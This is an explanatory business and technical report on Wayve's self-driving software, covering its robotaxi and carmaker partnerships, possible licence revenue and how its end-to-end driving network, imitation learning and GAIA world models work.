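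The project with Nvidia, Uber and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn is the only one that involves a substantial number of vehicles. Nvidia is to supply the software and computers, Foxconn is to help with hardware and systems integration, and Stellantis is to build the cars. Van Reviewer reports that Uber expects to start with 5,000 of them in the United States. Auto Express quotes a plan in which the 5,000 would go to selected cities worldwide, starting in the United States. The 5,000 cars are an expectation rather than an order, and they would not use Wayve's software. Wayve could lose business if this project succeeds, because Uber would then have a Stellantis robotaxi that works without Wayve's software.

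Stellantis's work with Pony.ai is further along than its work with Wayve. In their 2025 MoU, the two companies planned to test vans in Luxembourg and then expand gradually to other European cities from 2026. Eight days before the announcement with Wayve, Stellantis and Pony.ai launched a test programme with Bolt in Luxembourg, using a midsize van on an L4-Ready Platform (Stellantis, 2026). They aim to be ready for fully driverless operation by the end of the programme, but have not said when it will end.

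Partnering with Stellantis is a way for Bolt to avoid falling behind Uber, its larger competitor. Ride-hailing brought in 82% of Bolt's revenue in 2024, according to Sacra's *Bolt-Stellantis Level 4 Partnership*, so Bolt could suffer badly if Uber had robotaxis and it did not. Stellantis benefits from selling to both companies.

On 23 October, the day Stellantis and Wayve announced their project with the French government, Stellantis also announced one with Bolt and the Métropole du Grand Paris, the authority that covers Paris and its surrounding municipalities. This second project would begin in 2028 in up to five municipalities and expand to about 30 by 2030, if it gets the necessary approvals. Stellantis names Pony.ai as the potential software supplier. The partners have submitted their plan to ADACities, a European Commission initiative for self-driving vehicles in cities.

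The plans for both French projects include Nvidia's Hyperion and Halos, so much of the hardware would be the same whether the software came from Wayve or Pony.ai. This makes it easier for Stellantis to change suppliers, or to use different ones for different customers. Engineers would still have to test each combination of car and software, and regulators would have to approve it, but Stellantis is in a good position to bargain with Wayve over price.

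### Uber's side of the agreement

Uber tried to develop its own self-driving cars but sold that business in 2020. It now relies on other companies for the technology and competes mainly through its app and large customer base. It has owned shares in Wayve since 2024.

Under the plan announced in February 2026, Uber would own and operate the cars that run Wayve's software. In Uber's usual business, drivers provide the cars and pay for fuel, repairs and insurance, so a driver who stays at home costs the company almost nothing. If Uber owned the robotaxis, it would bear their daily loss in value even when nobody booked them.

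If a robotaxi cost £80,000 and lasted five years (both figures are invented), it would lose £16,000 in value each year, or about £44 a day. That would add 22 pence to the cost of each paid kilometre if the car carried passengers for 200 kilometres a day, or 88 pence if it carried them for only 50. Charging, cleaning, insurance, remote help and whatever fee Wayve charges would be extra.

Uber is well placed to keep the cars busy because it already has the customers. It can send robotaxis to the areas with the most demand and use human drivers for other trips, including those the software can't handle. This helps explain why Wayve would want Uber as a partner. Wayve could license its software without financing a fleet or persuading millions of people to download another app.

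Uber is also the obvious buyer for Stellantis's cars, though the June agreement does not settle who will buy them. Uber could instead pay a specialist such as Moove to own and maintain them.

Wayve is one of many companies in Uber's robotaxi plans. InsideEVs writes in *Uber, Stellantis, And Wayve Want To Blanket The World In Robotaxis* that Uber seems to have spent the past year joining every major robotaxi project it could, and mentions Lucid, Rivian, Volkswagen, Nissan and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. Pony.ai also plans to offer its cars on Uber's app, starting in the Middle East, according to techannouncements' *Stellantis and Pony.ai Team Up to Develop Robotaxis Across Europe*. Sacra lists two more software companies, WeRide and May Mobility. Waymo already takes bookings through Uber in a few cities.

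Among these partners, Waymo, Zoox, Pony.ai, WeRide, May Mobility and Nvidia compete with Wayve because they have their own driving software. Nissan's prototype robotaxi uses Wayve's software, so a deal between Nissan and Uber would help Wayve. Uber has also made larger commitments to other companies. The Miami Herald reports a robotaxi investment in Rivian of more than $1 billion, compared with the roughly $300 million that Uber has conditionally promised Wayve.

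If Wayve's software is late, Uber can send its customers to another company's cars, so it does not need to know which software will turn out best. Wayve would find Uber much harder to replace because it has no comparable choice of ride-hailing apps, at least among the partnerships it has announced.

### A sensible division of labour or a cheap option?

There is a good case for the June agreement's division of work, in which each company would do the part it knows best. Uber and Stellantis have both given up expensive attempts to develop their own self-driving technology, and Wayve has no experience of mass-producing cars or running a taxi service. If the software works in several makers' cars, Wayve can also spread its development costs over many more vehicles than one carmaker could sell.

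Stellantis's chief executive similarly believes that working with Wayve can make L2++ driver-assistance systems cheaper and quicker to develop, according to *Stellantis et Wayve* (Tessier, 2026). The saving may be smaller for robotaxis, since Stellantis would still have to pay for the backup systems and help to prove that the whole car is safe without a driver. But it would cost Stellantis even more to also develop the software on its own.

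The lack of binding terms isn't suspicious in itself, because the companies had yet to specify the car in June and any price or delivery date would have been a guess. The MoU lets their engineers and lawyers start work on the details, and because it isn't exclusive, each company can turn to other partners if one fails to deliver.

The sceptical view is that the June agreement benefits all three companies but costs them very little, and none of them can force the others to proceed. Stellantis can present itself as a robotaxi manufacturer without preparing a factory, and Uber can add another partner to its list. Wayve gains publicity, and its vice president Kaity Fischer called the agreement a "strong signal that the industry is converging around Wayve's technology". That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Stellantis and Uber have kept the freedom to work with Wayve's competitors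 and have used it.

New Atlas argues that Uber gets the best deal, because Stellantis and Wayve would bear the cost and risk of developing the cars while Uber collected the fares. This is partly right about development, but it gives too little weight to the cost of the fleet. If Uber bought 5,000 cars at a hypothetical price of £80,000 each, it would spend £400 million before carrying a passenger. Stellantis also hasn't yet taken on the "monumental financial risk" that New Atlas describes, because the MoU doesn't oblige it to build anything.

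The two views are compatible, because a division of labour can make sense before anyone has committed to it. For now, the agreement mainly gives the three companies the option of working together. In almost six months they have not announced an order, a production model or a launch city for a joint service, and Stellantis has named Pony.ai as the possible supplier for another project in Paris.

It is too early to conclude that they will let the option lapse. Carmakers commonly choose suppliers and order factory tooling at least two years before production starts, so a robotaxi for 2029 might not need firm contracts until 2027. The Nvidia project has less time: if Stellantis is to start building those cars in 2028, it and Uber should be close to signing a production contract. A firm order for the first 5,000 would show that Uber is willing to pay for Stellantis robotaxis, even if those cars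 don't use Wayve's software.

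## How does Wayve sell its software to carmakers?

Wayve licenses its AI Driver software to carmakers, which build it into their cars and sell it under their own product names. By early December 2026, it had production agreements with Nissan and Mercedes-Benz and a less firm partnership with Stellantis. All three cover driver assistance that a person must supervise, and the first cars are due in 2027 at the earliest. Wayve expects these cars to help pay for driverless software and supply data for it, but people in the industry have long disagreed about whether driver assistance can lead to driverless cars.

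### What a carmaker gets

A carmaker gets a trained driving model that uses the car's own computer and sensors. The carmaker also gets tools for collecting data from its cars, adjusting the model and testing the result in simulation, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve trains one large model and derives versions from it for individual cars. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that building a separate network for each application would overload the company.

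Kendall says in Stellantis's announcement that the two companies had a prototype running in less than two months, but Stellantis does not plan to launch the system until 2028. Most of the time in between goes on work that a prototype can skip. For example, customers will expect the system to cope with a camera covered in slush or warn them in time, while engineers can avoid taking a test car out in snow. The carmaker also has to make the software work with the rest of the car and show regulators that the result is safe.

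Carmakers can also adjust how the car drives. Kendall says manufacturers care about whether a car's "driving personality" suits the brand. A luxury brand might want gentler braking, while a sports brand might want quicker starts. The companies have not published what a carmaker may change. There must be limits, since some settings, such as the gap to the car in front, affect safety as well as comfort.

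Wayve largely lets carmakers choose the sensors. It trains its model on data from cars that have only cameras and from cars that also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Nissan's prototypes carry 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar, according to S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation*. Using only cameras is cheaper, but unlike radar, they work poorly in fog or against a low sun. Lambert (2026) points out in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Tesla removed radar from its cars, whereas Wayve added it to its latest system.

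The carmaker also chooses the chip, within limits, because a driving model has to finish its calculations many times a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost three metres in a tenth of a second. If engineers move the model to a slower chip, they may have to shrink it and then check that it still drives as well.

Wayve's partnership with Qualcomm is meant to save carmakers much of this work. In March 2026 the two companies announced a package that combines the AI Driver with Snapdragon Ride, Qualcomm's family of car chips. Qualcomm also supplies the "active safety" software, which handles functions such as automatic emergency braking (Qualcomm, 2026). The package is intended for everything from basic hands-off assistance to systems that let the driver look away. For Level 4 robotaxis, the companies only "intend to explore" using Qualcomm's chips. AMD and Arm, which invested in April, have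 not announced a car that will combine their chips with Wayve's software.

### Who answers for faults

In all three carmaker deals, the person at the wheel stays responsible for the driving. If the software is defective, the carmaker normally has to recall the cars because it certified them for sale. It may then try to recover the cost from its suppliers. The contracts presumably set Wayve's share of that cost, but the companies have not disclosed those terms.

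New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let someone hurt in a crash claim against the maker of a faulty component as well as the carmaker, so Wayve could face claims from people with whom it has no contract.

Finding the cause of a crash may be harder than deciding who pays for it. If a Nissan brakes too late for a cyclist, Nissan's own lidar system might have missed her, a computer from another supplier might have responded slowly, or Wayve's model might have predicted her path wrongly. Investigators would need detailed recordings from the car to tell which happened. A fault would matter more at Level 4, because no driver would be there to prevent the crash or share the blame.

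### The three carmaker agreements

| | Nissan | Stellantis | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2025 | 21 May 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Form | Definitive agreements | Technology partnership | Definitive production agreement |
| Level | L2+ at first | L2++ | Assistance; no level stated |
| Models | "Broad" range, none named | None named | None named |
| First market | Japan | North America | Not stated |
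| First cars | Fiscal year 2027 | 2028 | By September 2028 |

A definitive agreement is a final contract, unlike the June memorandum on robotaxis. But it usually doesn't oblige the carmaker to sell a particular number of cars, and none of the three carmakers has announced a number.

Nissan's contract is the oldest and the most detailed. Nissan will put the AI Driver into the next generation of ProPILOT, a driver-assistance system that it launched in 2016 and later extended to hands-off driving, according to GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve*. The prototypes combined Wayve's software with Nissan's own Ground Truth Perception, which uses lidar. Just Auto reports that Nissan plans to use the system in mass-produced cars in Japan, North America and other markets, and says it is the first carmaker to commit to Wayve's software at scale. Japan's fiscal year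 2027 starts in April 2027, so the first car could arrive as late as March 2028.

In October 2026 Nissan chose the French parts maker Valeo as the main system supplier for this version of ProPILOT. Valeo will combine the AI Driver with its own hardware and software (Leggett, 2026, *Valeo selected by Nissan as partner for ProPILOT*). Carmakers often want one large supplier to be responsible for the complete system, and Valeo has far more experience than Wayve of delivering parts to factories on time. The arrangement spares Wayve some of that work but puts another company between Wayve and Nissan.

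Nissan will also have competition at home, as other Japanese carmakers plan to introduce Level 2++ cars from the same fiscal year (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan*). Nissan's system looked exceptional in Tokyo in 2025, but it may be fairly ordinary by the time customers can buy it.

Wayve's deal with Stellantis is less firm. Stellantis "plans to integrate" the AI Driver into STLA AutoDrive, its shared system for automated driving, but has not called the agreement definitive. The companies presented it as a "strategic partnership" on the sidelines of Stellantis's investor day, according to Claims Journal's *Stellantis, Wayve Target 2028 Driver-Assist Launch* (2026).

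In February 2025 Stellantis presented the original version of STLA AutoDrive, a Level 3 system that it had developed itself for speeds of up to 60 km/h, according to S&P Global. Reuters reported that August that Stellantis had shelved the system, partly because of its cost. With Wayve, Stellantis is now aiming for a lower level of automation on many more roads. That may well be the better product, because a system that works only in motorway traffic jams is no use on most journeys.

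Mercedes-Benz has signed a firm contract but disclosed little about it. The AI Driver is to provide "urban and highway point-to-point driving assistance", with the first cars due within two years. Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, counts it as Wayve's third production deal in nine months, which is only right if Stellantis's looser partnership counts as one. The technical work has at least begun. Lambert writes that Wayve has already fitted the software to Mercedes-Benz's hardware, its MB.OS operating system and its map interfaces. (The AI Driver does not need an HD map, but any car needs some kind of map to plan a route.)

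It is less clear why Mercedes-Benz needs another system of this kind. It already planned to offer point-to-point assistance in German cities from the end of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system*. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the work with Wayve would bring the technology to "a broader range of customers". That might mean cheaper models or more countries, or it might just be promotional language.

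### What the licences could earn

Wayve does not publish its fee per car. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies chips and software for driver assistance, has reported average revenue of around $50 per system in recent years. Most of those systems do much less than Wayve's AI Driver, so $50 is probably near the low end of what Wayve charges.

Retail prices put an upper limit on what a supplier of driving software can earn per car. At the start of 2026, Mercedes-Benz planned to charge American customers $3,950 for three years of MB.Drive Assist Pro, while Tesla charged $8,000, or $99 a month, for its Full Self-Driving package, according to EVMagz. Tesla ended the one-time purchase option in February. The supplier would get only part of such a price, because the carmaker also has to pay for sensors, a powerful computer and customer support.

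The following illustration uses a fee of $50, as at Mobileye, and an invented fee of $500:

| New cars a year with the AI Driver | Income at $50 per car | Income at $500 per car |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 1 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| 3 million | $150 million | $1.5 billion |

Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz together sell roughly ten million vehicles a year, so one million would be about a tenth of their output. If Wayve loses £280 million a year, a crude estimate based on its staff numbers, it would need to sell its software for about 750,000 cars a year at $500 per car to break even. At $50 per car, it would need 7.5 million cars a year, which is hardly realistic. Wayve's business therefore depends on carmakers paying much more for its software than they pay for ordinary driver assistance.

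Wayve's revenue also depends heavily on whether it gets paid for every car that carries the software or only for those whose owners use it. Suppose a carmaker installs the system in a million cars and charges $99 a month for it, of which Wayve receives a fifth. Each subscriber would bring Wayve about $240 a year. If one owner in ten subscribed, Wayve would earn $24 million a year, far less than the $500 million it would get from a flat fee of $500 per car. But subscription revenue would continue after the sale and grow as more cars reached the road.

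A robotaxi could earn Wayve much more than a private car. If it carried passengers for 200 kilometres a day, 350 days a year, and Wayve received 10 cents per kilometre (another invented figure), it would earn Wayve $7,000 a year. Over five years that would be $35,000, the same as the $500 fee on 70 private cars. But Wayve would need more than 70,000 robotaxis to earn $500 million a year, about 60 times as many as WeRide had at the end of 2025. Private cars could let Wayve reach large volumes without waiting for anyone to build a fleet of that size.

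### Can driver assistance grow into driverless driving?

Wayve bases its strategy on its claim that the same underlying model can serve everything from L2+ to Level 4. In April 2026, Kendall said in Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* that driverless operation in every vehicle was "clearly the steady state". He doesn't think the industry can get there just by launching robotaxis one city at a time.

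Carmakers can sell supervised driving software that still makes mistakes, because the driver is there to correct them. Wayve can therefore earn money years before it has a driverless product. A company that builds only robotaxis depends on its investors' money until it can remove the driver, and for some time afterwards.

The technical part is that a large number of private cars would encounter more rare events than a small robotaxi fleet. If a car encountered a rare situation, such as a horse loose on a dual carriageway, once every ten million kilometres, 1,000 robotaxis each driving 70,000 kilometres a year would encounter it seven times a year. A million private cars each driving 12,000 kilometres a year would encounter it 1,200 times, and Wayve could train its model on many different versions of it.

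Wayve would benefit from those encounters only if it received the recordings. A car with a dozen cameras produces far too much video to upload it all, so the software has to pick out the useful moments. Owners may have to agree, and carmakers will want a say in how data from their customers' cars is used. GreenFleet reports that both Nissan and Wayve will be able to collect driving data. The companies have not said whether Wayve may use it to improve software for Nissan's competitors.

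Waymo's founders and managers drew the opposite conclusion from their own experience. In 2013, when Waymo was still a project inside Google, employees tried out a motorway driving system on condition that they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars showed some of them using their phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. Google dropped the product and concentrated on cars that would need no driver. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, argued in 2021 that a company could not turn driver assistance into a fully autonomous system by gradually improving it.

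One reason is that the last failures take the most work to fix. Suppose that supervised software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres, and a driverless car must make no more than one every ten million. The developers have to cut the failure rate by a factor of 1,000, which means halving it about ten times. If each halving takes six months, they need five years. That is optimistic, because developers usually fix the common problems first, and the rest are rarer and less alike. But a large model may learn something from one unusual event that helps it with others, and Wayve is betting on this. The main technical disagreement between the two sides is about how fast the failure rate will fall from here, and Wayve has not published the figures that would help to resolve it.

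Hardware is the other reason a private car sold in 2028 with Wayve's assistance is unlikely to become driverless through a software update. A driverless car needs backup braking, steering and power. Observatorio Global UDLAP argues that Wayve would probably also need additional sensors for safe full autonomy, which would shrink the cost advantage it has over Waymo from using ordinary sensors.

Tesla has been trying to make this happen the longest. In 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Elon Musk, its chief executive, conceded in January 2025 that many of them would need a new computer. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin that June, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. In May 2026, Musk expected cars without human monitors to become widespread in the United States that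 year, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

Those rides are the best evidence for Wayve's side, since Tesla's robotaxi software grew out of the driver assistance it sells to ordinary customers. Krafcik's claim was too strong if he meant that nobody could turn driver assistance into robotaxi software. But Tesla took more than nine years from its 2016 announcement to offer even a few such rides, although it had millions of cars supplying data and fully controlled their design. Wayve's software is not yet in any customers' cars on the road, and the company will have to share control with several manufacturers.

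Mobileye has supplied driver-assistance systems for well over 100 million cars, mostly with a single camera, but that scale did not by itself produce a driverless car. For robotaxis, it reuses the camera software and adds radar and lidar, which can detect obstacles independently of the cameras. The finished system is quite different from its driver-assistance products.

Momenta, a Chinese company that also sells driver assistance to carmakers while developing robotaxis, is probably the closest match to Wayve. Mercedes-Benz chose it at the end of 2025 for a Level 4 robotaxi project that uses the new S-Class. Mercedes-Benz evidently believes that a driver-assistance supplier can move to driverless cars, but only rides with nobody in the driver's seat would show that Momenta can do it.

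Waymo reached driverless service without first selling driver assistance. It has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020 and now has thousands of robotaxis. Its approach was extremely expensive, though, and starting with driver assistance could still work. In 2025 Waymo also began exploring with Toyota how its technology might be used in private cars. If that works out, Waymo could sell carmakers a system that has already driven without supervision, which would make it a difficult competitor for Wayve.

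It is therefore plausible that one model can improve from assistance to driverless use, and Tesla has partly demonstrated this. But private cars will come too late to do much to pay for or train Wayve's first driverless service, though they could help it expand one later. The first Nissan will not be on sale before April 2027, and it will take longer for a large number of cars to reach the road. Until then, Wayve has to rely on its investors for money and on test cars, dashcams and partners' fleets for data.

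### Commercial risks

Carmakers that sign contracts with Wayve can also use other suppliers. Nissan's N7, an electric saloon sold in China, already uses Momenta's software. Mercedes-Benz now has three sets of self-driving software, by Lambert's count. It works with Wayve and Momenta, and uses Nvidia's technology in its new generation of driver assistance and in a planned S-Class robotaxi for Uber. Stellantis has also spread its robotaxi projects across several suppliers.

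Using several suppliers raises a carmaker's testing costs, but it helps the carmaker negotiate lower prices and protects it if one supplier fails. If Wayve asked Mercedes-Benz for $500 per car and a competitor offered a similar system for $300, Mercedes-Benz could use the competitor's system in its next model. Switching would be harder for a car already in production. Wayve's best protection is therefore to get its software into as many models as possible while it is still better than the alternatives, and to keep improving it after the cars are sold.

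Nvidia is in an unusually strong position because it is Wayve's investor, supplier and competitor. It sells its own complete driving system, DRIVE AV, which was due to reach American roads in the Mercedes-Benz CLA by the end of 2026. Nvidia describes that launch as the start of a broader rollout across the car industry. In January, Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and Uber also presented an S-Class robotaxi, which is a direct alternative to a robotaxi with Wayve's software. The three companies want to take the S-Class robotaxi to major cities around the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz Move Forward With Planned Robotaxis* (2026).

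Nvidia could afford to sell its own software cheaply, or even include it with its chips, which would make it difficult for Wayve to charge $500. It has little reason to drive Wayve out of business, though, since it sells processors whichever software carmakers choose. The risk to Wayve's price makes its work with Qualcomm and AMD more important, because a carmaker that avoids Nvidia's chips is less likely to take Nvidia's software. Qualcomm could also compete with Wayve, since it has developed driver-assistance software with BMW and calls the AI Driver an "additional option" for its customers.

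Free software could also push prices down. A week after its appointment at Nissan, Valeo announced a project with KE:SAI (2026), a non-profit research lab, to build a general driving system and release the code, trained models and datasets openly. The partners want to match and then beat the best results on the main public driving benchmarks. Even a system that scored well would need much more work before a carmaker could put it on the road. Somebody would have to test it, adapt it to each car and take responsibility for its failures. Valeo's business includes that kind of work, so if open models became good enough, it might one day offer Nissan a complete system without Wayve.

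The last risk is delay, which often has nothing to do with Wayve. For example, software problems elsewhere in the Volkswagen group held up the electric Porsche Macan by about two years. Wayve's income also depends on carmakers finishing their new models, operating systems and computers on time. If a model that would have sold 200,000 cars a year arrived a year late, Wayve would wait another year for the first $100 million in fees, at the invented price of $500 per car, while still paying the engineers who support the model. A long delay would also weaken the product, because the carmaker would have chosen the car's chips and sensors years before the first customer could try them.

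## How does Wayve's driving software work?

Wayve's software is a large neural network that uses data from a car's cameras and other sensors to plan the car's path. Wayve trains it largely on recordings of people driving, so engineers don't have to write a rule for every situation. The company has described its research models in detail, but not the exact network that drives its cars. The best sources on that network are Wayve's papers, interviews with its staff, and a few accounts from passengers.

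### From camera images to steering

Suppose a Wayve car is driving at 30 km/h along a London street. A van is stopped at the left-hand kerb, and a cyclist ahead is about to pull out to pass it.

The car's computer feeds the latest camera images into the network, together with the car's speed and intended route. It does this about ten times a second, and each time the network processes tens of millions of numbers, according to Ingenia. At 30 km/h, the car travels about 83 centimetres between sets of images.

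The network's first layers condense these numbers into a much smaller set that represents the street. During training, the network learns to keep information that helps it choose a good path, without engineers specifying what each number stands for. This information probably includes the cyclist's distance from the van, and it could include whether she glances over her shoulder.

Later layers turn this picture into a path. The car might slow to 15 km/h, stay behind the cyclist until she has passed the van, and then overtake with plenty of room. The network doesn't need a separate step to predict what she will do, because paths that ignored her likely movements would have scored badly in training.

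Ordinary control software can then work out how far to turn the wheel and how hard to brake. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), a Wayve paper, points out that classical control methods are still very effective at following a path. A tenth of a second later, the network gets new images and plans again. If the cyclist has stopped to let the car pass, the new path will be different.

*AI that drives change* (Welsch, 2026) describes a similar moment on a London test ride, when a man stepped out from behind a parked car and the Wayve car braked to a halt before the safety operator touched the pedals. Welsch was writing for Microsoft, an investor in Wayve, but *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, also describes a Wayve car avoiding jaywalkers and cyclists in heavy traffic. These rides show that the car can handle such situations, but not how often it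 fails.

### How a system of separate modules differs

In a traditional self-driving system, a perception module would detect the cyclist and record, for example, a bicycle 14 metres ahead moving at 12 km/h. Another module would locate the car on an HD map, often to within a few centimetres. A prediction module might estimate a 70% chance that she would pull out, and a planning module would then choose a path that followed rules such as leaving 1.5 metres when overtaking.

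If this car hit the cyclist, engineers could check whether the perception module had failed to detect her or the prediction module had predicted her movement wrongly. But each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the description of a cyclist can't include a glance over the shoulder, the planning module never gets that clue. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) argues that the modules also depend on each other in complicated ways, which makes it hard to extend the system to more difficult driving.

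HD maps require surveying each city and keeping the survey up to date, which is why Wayve advertises its software as "mapless". Jürgen Dickmann, an engineer who took part in a Mercedes-Benz self-driving trip in 2013, recalls that the older approach required redoing part of the engineering and safety work for every new region or car model (Dickmann, 2025, in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*).

This contrast was sharper when Kendall founded Wayve than it is now. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large foundation model that Waymo can also train from end to end. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly. Another, built on Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third predicts what other road users will do, produces HD maps and proposes paths for the car. Waymo has also released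 *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset for end-to-end driving in rare situations. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Tesla trains a single network on data from its customers' cars.

Waymo's and Wayve's driving software now differ mainly in how much explicit structure they keep. Waymo's model still produces lists of objects and road layouts that engineers and other software can check. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that systems combining rules with machine learning often add cost and complexity, and can combine the worst of both approaches.

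Waymo's record counts against the strong version of that view, because it shows that a system can keep some structure and still work well. By December 2025 its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, and it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. A purer end-to-end network might do as well with the same sensors and data, but nobody has published that comparison.

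### Learning by imitation

Wayve's network first goes through pre-training, in which it learns how objects move, how the views from different cameras fit together, and how the car's own speed changes what the cameras will record next. Alex Persin, who leads this stage at Wayve, compares it to the first 16 years of a person's life, before any driving lessons. Later training teaches the network to drive.

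Much of that teaching consists of imitation. For each recorded moment *i*, the network receives the sensor data *o*ᵢ and the intended route *g*ᵢ, and proposes an action π(*o*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ). The recording shows the action *a*ᵢ that the human driver took. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network to make the average squared gap between the two as small as possible over all *N* moments:

(1/*N*) Σ ‖π(*o*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ‖²

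If the human driver passed a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare and the network's path would have left 1.1 metres, the difference is 0.4 metres and the squared error is 0.16. The training program then slightly changes the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce that error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples.

The formula includes the route because images alone don't determine the right action. From the same position at a junction, a driver might turn left or go straight on, depending on the route. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) proposed also giving the network a navigation command, and tested this in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck. Wayve soon used the method in a full-sized car, and *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019) reports tests over 35 kilometres of public roads.

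Different drivers also make different reasonable choices, and averaging them can be dangerous. Suppose half the drivers in the recordings slow to 10 km/h behind the cyclist, and half pass her at 30 km/h before she reaches the van. The squared error is smallest at 20 km/h, which might put the car beside the van at the same time as the cyclist. Developers can avoid this by having the network propose several paths, each with a probability, and choosing one.

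### Why small errors compound

A network trained to imitate human drivers can match them closely on the recordings and still drive badly, because its own mistakes change the situations it faces next. If its planned path points half a degree too far towards oncoming traffic, a car at 30 km/h drifts about 7 centimetres off its line every second, or 36 centimetres in five seconds. Careful drivers rarely drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the network is more likely to make another mistake.

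Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic analysis of this problem in 2010. Suppose that the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first of *T* steps then costs *T* wrong steps, a mistake at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected total is about

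ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε*T*²/2,

which is within their general bound of ε*T*². The important part is the square: a drive that is twice as long can go wrong four times as badly.

A network that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions would average 0.06 wrong decisions in a minute if it recovered immediately from each mistake, and about 18 if it never recovered. Over ten seconds, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.5, so making the drive six times longer multiplies the errors by six in the first case and by 36 in the second. Real networks fall somewhere in between because they can correct many small deviations.

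### Corrections, rewards and simulation

The most direct remedy is to collect examples of recovery. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the network drive, asking an expert what to do in the situations that resulted, and adding the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from a mistake with few further errors, the expected errors under this method grow only in proportion to the length of the drive.

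When a supervising driver takes over from the software, the recording shows both the situation the network created and how the driver responded. Wayve can also recreate these moments in a simulator called Ghost Gym, according to *GAIA World Model Series & End-to-End Driving Platform* (2026), an outside summary of the company's research. Engineers can then check whether later versions of the software repeat the mistake.

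In reinforcement learning, the network instead tries actions and receives a reward for good results, so it can learn from its own mistakes without a human example for each one. Wayve used this method in its first well-known experiment. Kendall and colleagues fitted a two-seat Renault Twizy with a single camera and had it learn to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road at up to 10 km/h. The reward was the car's forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the network scored best by driving as far as possible without help.

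The researchers' best version first compressed the camera images. It learned the task in 11 attempts, over 15 minutes and less than 200 metres of driving, and then drove the whole road without help. A version that worked directly from the images needed 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and the driver had to take over once in the test. A car that only drove straight ahead needed help 11 times. These results were impressive for 2018, but the car only learned to stay in its lane, and the researchers tested it on the road where it had trained. The paper also explains that the method gets harder to use as a car improves, because there is little to learn from when the driver rarely takes over.

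Trial and error on real roads would be dangerous, so companies do most of it in simulation. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another model evaluates the driving. In 2018, Wayve had a simple simulator, a network of only 100,000 parameters that predicted images of the road measuring 30 by 3 pixels. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) describes a single Wayve system trained both to predict the scene and to drive. In a public driving simulator, it scored 31% higher than the previous best system in a town and weather that were new to it.

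A network trained in simulation can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If simulated cyclists always noticed the car and braked, for example, the network might learn to pull in front of them.

### Fitting a large model into a car

A data centre can run a much larger model than a car can. For example, a model with ten billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 20 gigabytes of memory, and the car's computer would have to read all of it ten times a second. A model with one billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need only one gigabyte.

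Distillation is the usual way to shrink a model without losing too much performance. A small "student" model learns to copy a large "teacher". In the cyclist example, the teacher might give an 80% probability to staying behind her, 19% to passing slowly with a wide gap, and 1% to passing at full speed. The recording shows only that the human driver stayed behind. By copying all three percentages, the student also learns that passing slowly was a reasonable alternative, unlike passing at full speed.

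Waymo says that it distils its driving models in this way. Wayve has been less specific about how it derives the versions for individual cars from its large model, though distillation would be a natural way to do it. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the large model accounts for more than 99% of the cost and effort.

The smaller model needs its own tests because it may copy the larger model almost perfectly in ordinary traffic but fail in the rare situations that developers wanted the larger model to handle.

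### GAIA

GAIA is Wayve's series of world models. They generate driving videos, which Wayve uses to train and test its driving software. A user can start from a real recording, have the simulated car steer differently, and get a video of what might have happened.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GAIA-1 | 2023 | 6.5 billion, plus 2.6 billion to produce the video | 4,700 hours from London |
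| GAIA-2 | 2025 | 8.4 billion | About 25 million two-second clips from the UK, US and Germany |
| GAIA-3 | 2025 | 15 billion | About ten times as much as GAIA-2 |

GAIA-1 works much like a language model. It turns each image into 576 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, repeatedly predicts the next token, and converts the result back into video. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) shows the model producing different futures from the same clip. In one, an oncoming vehicle reverses to let the car through, and in another the car gives way. When the researchers forced the simulated car out of its lane, an oncoming driver swerved to avoid it, although the training data contained no such mistakes by Wayve's drivers. The researchers also accurately predicted the full model's performance from smaller models trained with less than a twentieth of the computing power. GAIA-1 could not generate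 video in real time.

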